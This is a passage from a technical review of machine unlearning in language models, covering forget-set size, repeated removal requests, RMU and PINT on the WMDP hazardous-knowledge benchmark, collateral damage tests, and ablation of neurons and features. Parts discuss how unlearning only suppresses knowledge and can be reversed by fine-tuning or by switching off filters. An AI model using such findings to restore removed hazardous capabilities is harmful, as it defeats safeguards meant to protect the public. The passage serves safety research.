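| Retained authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unknown facts doubled the forget set and barely changed how much the model forgot about the targets, but it greatly increased the damage to what the model knew about the retained authors. Unlike most experiments that enlarge the forget set, this one kept the number of updates the same and reached nearly the same depth of forgetting, so neither can explain the extra damage. The difference was smaller in the text the model generated, where the ROUGE score for retained authors was 0.640 without the unknown facts and 0.609 with them.

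To explain the damage, Kim and colleagues approximate the effect of a single update. If $g_F$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_R$ is the gradient on the retain set, a gradient ascent step of size $\eta$ changes the retained loss by about

$$\Delta L_R \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_R\rangle$$

The more the two gradients point in the same direction, the more the step harms retained knowledge. When half of the forget set is unknown, $g_F$ is the average of the gradient for the known facts and the gradient for the unknown ones, so Kim and colleagues could measure the contribution of each. The gradient for the unknown facts overlapped much more with the retain-set gradient throughout training. Kim and colleagues suggest that the update can erase something specific when a fact is known, but can only make answers of that kind less likely in general when it is unknown.

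Gradient ascent probably makes this worse, because it pushes hardest on answers with a low probability, and an unknown answer already has one. NPO would offer little protection at first, because it lowers an answer's weight according to how far the answer's probability has fallen since unlearning began. An answer that was improbable from the start still gets the full weight of 1.

The same experiment shows a limit to the coreset effect. Removing five facts about an author did not remove the five other known facts about that author. The probability of those facts fell only about as much as that of facts about unrelated retained authors. In the biology experiments, a few texts were enough to suppress answers on the whole subject. The methods differed, but so did the material. Biology texts share a vocabulary, whereas an invented author's birthplace is unrelated to their book titles. Developers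 need only a sample of texts to suppress a subject, but they need to list every separate private fact they want to remove.

The forget set in these experiments affects both how many updates the model receives and what the method targets. Doubling it can double the training, add redundant examples that change nothing, or add facts the model had not learned, which does harm without removing any knowledge. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge the method removed, and a curve of damage against that number can take almost any shape depending on what the researcher adds and how long the training runs.

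### One request or many

A developer who receives removal requests over time must decide whether to apply each one to the latest model. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues removed 3.3 million tokens all at once and also in four equal parts, one after another. Retained performance tended to fall with each request, as it had when they enlarged a single forget set. If most runs stopped after one pass, the four small removals together involved about as many updates as the single large one, so the comparison does little to separate the effect of the total amount removed from the effect of repeated removal.

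Wuerkaixi and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it matched the level of forgetting. Removing the same total in steps did more harm than removing it at once, so the extra harm came from the repetition.

Kim and colleagues' result may explain the cascading degradation that Wuerkaixi and colleagues describe. A request to unlearn something already partly erased acts like a forget set containing facts the model doesn't know, and gradient ascent pushes hardest where there is least left to remove. Kim and colleagues note the similarity to repeated unlearning of partly forgotten information.

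Repetition can also do harm if each round treats the latest model as its starting point. Suppose every round preserves 97% of the previous model's retained performance. Each loss would be hard to notice, but after 25 rounds only 47% of the original performance would remain. Terms meant to prevent damage don't stop these losses from accumulating if they compare the model with its immediate predecessor, because they then preserve the predecessor's errors along with its knowledge. NPO's weight also returns to 1 at the start of each round if the developer resets $\pi_0$. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues observed a rapid decline within 25 requests when they used gradient ascent, which fits this pattern, although they did not isolate the cause.

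These mechanisms suggest several remedies. A developer can compare every round with the original model and test whether the model retains the targeted information before trying to remove it. A developer can also confine each update to directions that earlier rounds did not use, as AlphaEdit does for edits, though its leakage over thousands of edits suggests that this protection weakens with repetition. DareU has no special protection against repeated unlearning, but it stayed close to the retrained model over five rounds, possibly because it rewards the model for reaching a fixed target instead of for moving ever further away.

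A filter that recognises questions about the subjects to be removed and blocks the answers would avoid cumulative damage to the model, because it leaves the weights unchanged. But the model would still contain all the knowledge, and anyone with access to the weights could run it without the filter.

The simplest way to avoid repeated removals from the same model is to save the original and, whenever a new request arrives, remove everything requested so far in one operation. This may not be acceptable for private data. Lee and colleagues point out that European law gives a developer 30 days to act on a request, so the developer can't combine requests that arrive a month apart, and keeping the original model means keeping a copy of what people asked to have deleted. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge before releasing a model has neither problem and can start again from the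 original as often as necessary.

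## Removing a whole hazardous domain and measuring what else is lost

Published results often suggest that removing a whole subject damages a model less than removing a few hundred facts. In 2024, RMU lowered one model's score on hazardous biology almost to the level of guessing, while the model's average on MMLU fell by one point. By 2026, another method had done the same for cybersecurity in a model with 70 billion parameters, with a loss of 0.2 points. Yet when researchers used RMU to remove one fact about each of 256 invented people, the model also lost most of the other facts it had learned about them. Much of the difference comes from how closely the knowledge tested for damage was related to the knowledge removed.

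### WMDP

A public test of how to build weapons would spread dangerous information, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* about knowledge that leads up to that information, lies near it or forms one component of it. They sort knowledge into three levels. Unlearning should preserve basic facts, such as the role of mitochondria, and remove the specialist knowledge that WMDP tests, such as expert-level virology. The third level, instructions for making a weapon, is the real danger, and a model without the specialist knowledge should be less able to provide them.

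As published, *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions cover a few specialist areas, including the history of bioweapons and research on viral vectors. "Removing biology" in these experiments therefore means removing only these areas, though they contain far more facts than TOFU's material about invented authors.

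Li and colleagues withheld another 122 biology questions because they were too sensitive to publish. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, at least for knowledge that a multiple-choice question can test. A high score doesn't show that a model could combine the facts into a working plan.

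### How RMU works

RMU trains the model to produce useless activations on hazardous text and unchanged activations on everything else. Let $h_t$ be the activation at one chosen layer for token $t$, and let $h_t^{(0)}$ be the activation that the original model would produce there. RMU minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\|h_t - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\|h_t - h_t^{(0)}\|^2$$

where $F$ and $R$ are the forget and retain sets. The vector $u$ has a random direction and a length of 1, and stays the same throughout training. The constant $c$ sets how far along that direction the activations should go, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly RMU protects retained text.

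Li and colleagues update only the feed-forward weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it. In Zephyr-7B they chose layer 7, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$, and tried at most 500 updates. The later layers keep their original weights, but they cannot process the activations they now receive on hazardous text, so the model's answers turn into gibberish. An early version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice. Further tests showed that the benefit came from enlarging the activations and not from the direction, so Li and colleagues switched to a random direction.

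The target $cu$ is the same for every token, which may explain why RMU can handle a whole domain so cheaply. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the first term of the loss into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\|h_t - c\,u\|^2 = \|\bar{h} - c\,u\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\|h_t - \bar{h}\|^2$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over $m$ tokens. The first term moves the average toward the target, and the second pulls the activations together. If the activations all reach the same point, the later layers cannot distinguish one pathogen from another, however many the model learned about in training. The model only has to distinguish hazardous text from text it should still handle normally, which is easy when the two are very different.

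Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the WMDP biology questions as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also collected general biology papers to use as a retain set, but their unlearning method, RMU, worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because related text led the model to relearn what it had lost. As a result, the training objective does little to protect harmless virology.

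### From 7 billion to 70 billion parameters

The other methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse than RMU. One of them, SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, left the biology score at 50.2% and lowered the MMLU average from 58.1% to 40.7%. RMU lowered the scores to 31.2% on biology and 28.2% on cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and left the MMLU average at 57.1%. In the larger models Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, RMU lowered the biology score by more than 40 points and the MMLU average by 2.0 and 1.1 points, respectively.

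PINT, the method that Shkabrii and colleagues propose, has a less destructive aim. It changes the model's final representation of a text so that it no longer helps predict the next token of the forget set. To measure how much it still helps, PINT compares all pairs of positions in a batch of $m$ tokens:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH)$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is close to 1 if the representations at positions $i$ and $j$ are similar and close to 0 if they are not. $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the same token comes next at both positions and 0 otherwise. The matrix $H$ subtracts averages, so HSIC is high only if similar representations tend to precede the same token.

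Suppose a batch has four positions, two followed by "virus" and two by "protein", and any two representations are either identical or completely different. If the two "virus" positions share one representation and the two "protein" positions share another, HSIC is 0.25. If each representation instead occurs once before "virus" and once before "protein", HSIC is zero, because the representation no longer helps predict the next word. HSIC is also zero if all four representations are the same, which is the outcome RMU is designed to produce. Either outcome satisfies PINT's objective, so PINT can leave more of the model's internal distinctions intact. As in RMU, a second term keeps representations of retained text close to the original.

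In Llama-3-70B, PINT lowered the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while the MMLU average fell from 75.2% to 75.0%. A fairly large model can therefore be brought close to guessing on a hazardous domain with almost no loss on a general test. We can't conclude from this that unlearning is easier in larger models, because the 2024 experiments used a different method.

### A smaller target with a higher cost

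Shkabrii and colleagues also created a much smaller task, based on 1,024 invented people. Each person has one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. After a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had learned both, they tried to remove the occupations of 256 people while keeping their majors. RMU lowered accuracy on the occupations almost to the 12.5% expected from guessing, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19%. Trying other layers and settings did not solve this problem. PINT kept accuracy on the majors at 97%.

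RMU pushes the activations for a whole category of text towards a fixed point, which works badly here. A question about someone's occupation and a question about their major contain the same name and differ in only a few words, so moving the activations for one is likely to move the activations for the other too.

News articles were also harder to remove than hazardous knowledge. Shkabrii and colleagues ran seven methods, including PINT, on the MUSE news articles. With every method, the model lost at least a third of its performance on retained articles before it answered questions about the forgotten ones as poorly as the retrained model. Stopping the model from repeating the articles word for word reduced performance less, and with PINT the model kept 91% of its performance.

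The two kinds of experiment measure damage in different places, which may explain why removing a broad domain appears to do less damage than removing a small set of facts. The invented majors belong to the same people as the occupations, and MUSE tests retained articles from the same news source. Most of MMLU's 57 subjects, however, are unrelated to hacking or pathogens. If each subject counted equally, a fall from 65% to 25% in one subject would lower the average by only 0.7 points, and PINT's loss of 0.2 points would be compatible with a fall of 11 points in a single subject.

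### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The 2024 results already showed signs of a hidden loss. Li and colleagues reported separate scores for the MMLU subjects closest to the target. The table shows percent accuracy before and after they used RMU on biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | MMLU average | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
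| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

In Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, virology scores fell to about the level of guessing, and computer security scores fell by 20 and 38 points, respectively. College biology, which is less closely related to the target, lost about 5 points in both models. Li and colleagues consider the losses in virology and computer security a failure, because MMLU tests introductory knowledge of these subjects, which they had wanted to keep.

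Part of the loss might be unavoidable, because a model trained without any of the virology papers might also do badly on introductory virology. Li and colleagues had no such model for comparison. They seem to have expected a real loss of general ability from removing chemistry, since they included it in the test but did not try to remove it, doubting that the safety benefit would outweigh that loss.

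### Ripple curves

Two or three neighbouring subjects give only a rough picture of how damage spreads. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured it at many distances from the target. For an original model $\theta$, an unlearned model $\theta'$ and a target topic $c$, they define the ripple curve as

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c') \;\middle|\; d(c, c') = x\,\right]$$

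where $U$ is the share of questions about a topic that a model answers correctly and $d$ is the distance between two topics. If the original model answers 80% of the questions correctly at some distance and the unlearned model answers 65%, the curve has a height of 15 points there.

To build the test, Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to label each WMDP biology question by topic, producing 584 topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 most similar English Wikipedia articles by comparing numerical representations of the articles. They then used the model to extract facts from every article and turn them into 352,961 multiple-choice questions. For influenza B, for example, the most similar articles cover other influenza viruses. Viral pneumonia ranks a little lower, herd immunity ranks between 250th and 500th, and articles beyond the 500th are mostly unrelated.

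Paid workers mostly agreed with this ordering when the differences were large. Given one close and one distant article, they picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time, but they could not rank two distant articles better than chance. The curves are therefore more reliable over broad ranges than from one rank to the next.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, including RMU and gradient difference. With every method, the damage was greatest on topics close to the target and smaller further away, though some loss remained on distant topics. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, performance recovered smoothly with distance. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later fine-tuning, caused steep losses at all distances. An earlier comparison of the same unlearned models had reported little loss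 on MMLU.

Methods that suppressed topics near the target more strongly also tended to do more damage to distant topics, so a flatter curve may partly reflect weaker forgetting. The results also depended on when training stopped. Over eight successive checkpoints, accuracy fell steadily with RMU, whereas with ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered.

The curves were nearly the same in different base models. Rinberg and colleagues compared ELM in four models, from Mistral-7B to Yi-34B, and RMU in two. They conclude that the shape of the curve is a property of the method. That is plausible, but all these models learned from large collections of mostly English text, so they may also organise biology in similar ways. If so, the similarity between the curves would be little evidence about whether shared internal structure causes the damage.

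### The gap between WMDP and its nearest neighbours

Rinberg and colleagues also found that unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the nearest topics. Performance dropped less even on questions about the same topic that were worded differently. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suggest that current methods suppress particular wordings without changing the underlying concepts.

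Li and colleagues trained on research papers and never on WMDP questions, so at least for RMU, the explanation cannot be that training targeted the questions. More likely, an expert's question about a laboratory technique shares much of its vocabulary with those papers, while a question written from a Wikipedia article shares less. This would fit the coreset experiments, in which a few specialist terms were enough to make a model break down on biology.

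The size of the gap is uncertain because the scores come from two different tests. In RippleBench, the right answer is C for 44% of the questions and A for only 10%, so a broken model that always chose the same letter could score far above or below the 25% it would get on a test with evenly spread answers. Some RippleBench questions are also easy to guess. On a subset of the simpler ones, paid workers with no biology training answered 48% correctly without seeing the relevant facts. These problems matter less for the ripple curves, which compare two models on the same questions.

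If the gap is real, the method may suppress only the knowledge that resembles the training papers, even though the forget set covers a broad subject. The model would then lose harmless virology that the developer wanted to keep, while retaining related knowledge that could help someone rebuild what was removed.

### Knowledge holes

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage because the model only has to pick a letter. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended questions instead. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the answer.

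The test for nearby damage started with keywords from 200 of the texts behind WMDP's biology questions. A language model used the keywords to write 1,000 harmless questions, and a filter removed invalid ones and any answerable from the forget set, leaving 105. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 7.8, and none of its answers scored 1. After RMU, the average was 4.5, and 45.7% of the answers scored 1, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. The same model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

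Ko and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to find questions that the unlearned model would fail. On the 75 questions that remained after filtering, 98.7% of the answers after RMU received the lowest score, compared with none before. One of these questions asked how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry. The 98.7% shows that an automated search can find such failures, but not how often ordinary users would see them, because the search kept only questions that had already produced gibberish. The 45.7% is more informative about frequency, since nobody chose those questions by looking at the unlearned model's answers.

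Ko and colleagues also used three gradient-based methods to remove harmful behaviour represented by just 50 examples, on topics such as weapons and drug abuse. Afterwards, between 31.7% and 75.2% of the answers to closely related harmless questions received the lowest score. The average MMLU score changed little, from 53.5% to between 51.2% and 53.6%.

Domain removals seemed to do less damage mainly because researchers tested them further from the target. Removing a whole domain also appears to lower scores substantially on nearby questions, and unlearning a forget set of 50 examples also appears to have little effect on MMLU. The TOFU results fit this pattern, since most of the damage was to performance on questions about other invented authors. It remains unclear whether removing a broader target does more damage in itself, because none of these studies removed both a narrow and a broad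 target with the same method and to the same depth, then tested both at the same distance.

Adding the damaged questions to the retain set only partly helped. In one series with a gradient-based method, Ko and colleagues added the damaged questions they had found, then repeated the unlearning and the search, three times in all. Each new model failed on a new set of questions, and 87% to 95% of the answers received the lowest score. Fine-tuning an unlearned model directly on the damaged questions restored many of the answers but also brought back harmful responses in 10% or 90% of cases, depending on the training objective.

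### Removing Perl from a model

A programming language makes a useful test domain because a program either works or doesn't. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove the ability to program in Perl from the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. They gave the model 33 problems, with four attempts at each, and ran its programs against automatic tests. To limit collateral damage, they required that the pass rates for Python and Bash each fall by no more than 0.10 and that the loss on general text rise only slightly.

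In one run, a version of RMU was applied to all 36 layers and performance was measured often. The Perl pass rate started at 0.939 and declined slowly for more than 300 training steps, then fell from 0.455 to 0.114 between steps 367 and 373. A developer checking the model every 50 steps would have seen the skill half removed at one check and almost gone at the next.

A much smaller change inside the model can produce such a sharp fall. Suppose a program has 50 places where one wrong token would break it. If the model's accuracy at each place fell from 98.4% to 95.7%, the pass rate would fall from about 0.45 to 0.11. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because models with wide edits often produced truncated or empty outputs rather than programs with small mistakes.

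The probability of the correct tokens was a poor guide to how much of the skill remained. Proud and Fram compared several methods after each had lowered the average log-probability of correct Perl solutions by the same amount. With NPO, the model had lost only 8% to 15% of its original pass rate. With RepNoise, which pushes activations on the target towards random noise, the share lost jumped in a single step from 55–64% to 76–93%. Two removals with the same loss on the forget text may therefore differ widely in how much capability they remove.

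Proud and Fram next varied how many layers they edited. They ran each choice of layers five times and counted a run as a clean stop if the Perl pass rate fell by about half and damage stayed within all the limits. Editing only layer 6 gave a clean stop in all five runs, and in a pilot run the failed programs were still recognisable as Perl. Editing three, nine, 18 or all 36 layers gave a clean stop in at most two runs out of five.

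The choice of layers mattered less for facts than for Perl. When the target was a set of synthetic facts about who directed which film, editing one layer again succeeded in all five runs, but every wider choice of layers also succeeded at least twice. This may be because facts about different films depend less on one another than Perl does on general programming skills. The model can lose one director's name and retain the others, whereas a change that disrupts Perl syntax or the model's ability to finish a program is likely to affect Bash as well.

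This experiment varies the depth of removal and the share of the model that the edit touches, while the forget set stays the same size. The result shows that a collapse can occur as removal gets deeper, but it does not show that removing more knowledge causes a sudden collapse.

Proud and Fram give several reasons not to attribute the difference to the number of layers alone. Changing the set of layers also changed the location of the edits, the feed-forward weights trained and the overall strength of the edit. Placement matters, because in a pilot run an edit to layers 4, 7 and 11 caused no steady decline, while one to layers 6, 18 and 30 led to truncated or empty outputs. Proud and Fram also chose layer 6 with hindsight. For Perl, they selected each stopping point afterwards from saved checkpoints, whereas for the film facts they stopped training at the first clean check.

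Choosing when to stop was harder without that hindsight. Proud and Fram tried to stop during training in five new runs that edited all the layers, and three of them exceeded the limit on Bash damage before reaching the Perl target. In another five runs they included Bash in the retain set, and all five exceeded the limit before reaching the target. They graded the programs in these runs with an earlier system and did not design the runs to isolate the effect of adding Bash. Still, the runs give little reason to think that protecting one neighbouring skill is enough.

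Even the clean single-layer edits were easy to reverse with a little further training.

### What a low WMDP score can mean

A model can match the scores that made RMU and PINT look successful without losing any knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and moves activations away from the target's representations while the model runs. In Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and the MMLU average from 58.9% to 58.1%. RMU had lowered both scores by nearly the same amounts in the same model. Because the weights are unchanged, the model still contains everything it knew about cybersecurity, and switching off the intervention restores access to it.

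Li and colleagues argued that RMU does more than hide information. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for adversarial prompts also failed after 2,500 steps, although it had extracted the same answers from the original model in fewer than 50. Both tests are useful for a developer who keeps the weights private, but they examine what the model computes after RMU has scrambled its activations, so they cannot show whether the weights still hold the knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that editing only three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and they found that fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the score.

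Heavy damage to other abilities doesn't prove that the targeted knowledge is gone, either. Proud and Fram used RMU to try to remove geography facts from two Qwen3 models. Their deepest edits all exceeded the limits on damage to other abilities, and the edited models ranked the right completion first only 47% to 60% of the time. But when Proud and Fram asked whether each candidate answer was correct, the models gave the true answer the highest probability of "yes" for every fact they tested.

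Narrow suppression should therefore lower general test scores only slightly. A method that disrupts the model's response to specialist vocabulary can lower the WMDP score and damage introductory virology while leaving most of MMLU untouched. The domain-level results show that developers can do this with little loss in general scores, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. They don't show that removing a broad body of knowledge from the weights would do as little damage, because general scores can't distinguish removal from suppression and barely reflect damage to closely related knowledge.

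## Switching off neurons, features and circuits in growing numbers

Ablation lets researchers control the removed fraction directly, because they choose which parts of a model to switch off and how many. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, switched off neurons in order of their relevance to code. When the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model had lost 5% of its accuracy on general text, it had lost about 35% of its accuracy on code. When it had lost 80% on code, it had lost 20% on general text, so each further point lost on code came with more than twice as large a drop on general text as before.

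### What researchers switch off

The usual unit is the neuron, one entry of the middle vector in a feed-forward layer. If $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $w_k$ is the matching column of the second matrix $W$, the layer's output is

$$W\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x) = \sum_k a_k w_k$$

Ablating neuron $k$ sets $a_k$ to zero, which drops one term from the sum. Ablating an attention head likewise sets its output to zero.

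A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers work with features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. The value of $f_i$ is never negative and is zero for most features. Setting $f_i$ to zero removes the feature from the activation but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

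Researchers can also ablate pieces of a weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simpler matrices, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. Deleting some of these pieces changes the weights permanently, for every input.

To draw a dose–response curve, researchers score each component by its estimated relevance to the target, switch off progressively more of them, starting with the highest-scoring, and measure performance on the target and on everything else at each step. Both performance losses start at zero and end up very large, because a model with almost all its components switched off performs badly on everything. The ablation is more selective the further the target loss exceeds the other loss between these extremes.

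### Pruning neurons by their relevance to code

Pochinkov and Schoots scored each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation on code by its average on general text. A neuron averaging 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text would score about 6. In each of 50 steps, they switched off 2% of the feed-forward neurons and recalculated the scores in the damaged model, until no neurons were left.

Performance fell fairly smoothly. The target was always code, so the curve shows the effect of removal depth and the share of neurons removed, not the effect of a larger target. The retained skill also mattered, since Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

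The table shows the largest gap at any step, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text.

| Model | Trained with dropout | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pochinkov and Schoots found that feed-forward neurons were more specialised in models trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They had expected dropout to make models more redundant and their skills harder to separate. The comparison can't establish that dropout was the cause, because it covers four models that also differ in their data and design. But it suggests that training affects how cleanly a skill can later be removed.

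Narrower targets required removing much less of the network. In Llama 2 7B, switching off 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons lowered the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero, and the MMLU score fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. In an image classifier with 100 categories, pruning lowered accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero and accuracy on the other categories from 89.8% to 89.4%.

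### Self-repair

When a researcher switches off a component, later components sometimes take over its function, which is called self-repair. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores at every step partly for this reason, citing earlier work by McGrath and colleagues on what they named the hydra effect.

Suppose the right answer has a score of 10 and the best wrong answer has a score of 4. Component A supplies 8 of the 10 points. A later component, B, normally adds nothing to the right answer's score, but adds 6 points if A is removed. Removing A alone leaves the right answer with 8 points, so it still wins, and removing B alone changes nothing. Removing both leaves the right answer with 2 points, so the wrong answer wins.

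The curve for such a model could stay flat while backups compensate, then drop steeply once the ablation reaches them. This would look like threshold damage even though the last step removed no more information than earlier ones. Scores calculated only on the intact model would also miss B because it is inactive there.

Self-repair probably had a modest effect on the code experiments, since recalculating the scores worked only slightly better than pruning the same share of neurons in one step. The smooth curves don't rule out self-repair, because they average over many predictions. If each prediction fails abruptly at a different removed fraction, the average still declines smoothly. Self-repair can also hide collateral damage, since a retained skill that relies on backup components may look intact after one removal and fail after the next.

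### Clamping features for hazardous biology

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove WMDP's biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the biology papers. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. For gemma-2b-it, that left 172 of 1,273 questions.

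Farrell and colleagues first tested one feature, which responded to text about natural selection and mutations, on one question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to zero left the probability of the right answer above 99%. They then clamped the feature to negative values wherever it was active. Little changed at −5, but at about −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%.

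The feature's highest activation on the sampled text was 10.88, so this intervention goes well beyond switching the feature off and pushes its activation further below zero than it normally rises above it. Zeroing may have failed because other features carried the same information or because later layers compensated for the loss. Farrell and colleagues did not test either explanation.

They then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features in gemma-2-2b-it. Clamping 10 worked best, adding less loss on ordinary web text than clamping 20 or 50. The lower-ranked features were probably less specific to biology, so clamping them too increased damage faster than forgetting. The number of features made no clear difference to accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping lowered accuracy on those subjects more than RMU did but added less loss on web text.

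A later version of clamping improved this trade-off, so the damage was partly due to the original procedure. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that the later version retained more safe knowledge than either RMU or the original clamping.

### Disruption that looks like removal

Ablation puts a model into states that did not occur in training. Its later layers were trained on the output of intact earlier layers and may fail on anything else. Zero is also not always a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to zero removes the information in that variation and also shifts the layer's output by about 5 units on every token. Pochinkov and Schoots justify zeroing by observing that most neurons are usually near zero, though they found that some attention neurons have two common values.

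A fall in performance can therefore mean that the skill depended on the missing parts, or that the remaining parts could not handle unfamiliar input. The second explanation becomes more likely as more parts are removed. Plotting performance against the number of parts removed cannot distinguish the two explanations without a control.

In a control experiment, Farrell and colleagues used the original features to detect biology text but pushed the activations in random directions instead of the features' own. In gemma-2-2b-it, forgetting became much weaker and the added loss was higher, so the specific directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked as well as the real ones. The features in that model may have served mainly to recognise biology, and any large push was then enough to spoil the answer. RMU seems to affect hazardous text in much the same way.

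An ablation also can't show that knowledge is gone from the rest of the model. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the skill, and clamping leaves all the original knowledge in the weights.

### Which abilities fail first

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed weight directions without targeting any subject. They ranked the directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises when the weights move along them. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for a direction that thousands of different texts rely on and close to zero for one that matters only for a single memorised passage, because the other texts do not use it.

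For each weight matrix, they collected the inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ at its output over about 20 million tokens, then calculated

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^T], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^T]$$

$A$ plays the same role as the matrix $C$ in the editing formulas. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the weight matrix splits into pieces:

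$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,u_i v_j^T, \qquad c_{ij} = u_i^T W v_j$$

The estimated curvature of each piece is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. In three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, Merullo and colleagues kept enough of the highest-curvature pieces to make up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
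| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The losses could be very specific. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

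Accuracy fell much more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but changed by only a few points on countries' largest cities. Merullo and colleagues report these results for one setting, so the results show which abilities were most fragile at that level of removal, but not the full order in which abilities fail as more is removed.

If other removals also damage rarely used directions, tests of common knowledge will understate the harm. Hazardous specialist facts are probably fragile, but so are harmless ones. The edited model could still reason and use a supplied text, so a user with the right documents could replace much of the missing knowledge.

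The result also raises doubt about AlphaEdit's assumption that edits are safe in directions that ordinary facts barely use. Merullo and colleagues edited different matrices, but if the same pattern holds in the ones AlphaEdit edits, those directions may contain rare knowledge that a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts does not cover.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove 24 capabilities, one at a time, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They left the original weights fixed and trained a small addition to each matrix:

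$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, and the rank $r$, set to 2, limits how many independent directions the change can use. Training lowered the log-probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one and penalized the addition's effects on general text. The table shows some of the results. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 11.12 on Wikipedia text.

| Capability removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Perplexity after |
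|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 11.11 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4 | 19.4 | 11.21 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9 | 51.5 | 11.29 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5 | 75.0 | 11.04 |
| Dialogue | 82.5 | 0.0 | 13.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 | 24.1 | 17.18 |
| Memory and context | 75.0 | 41.7 | 18.01 |
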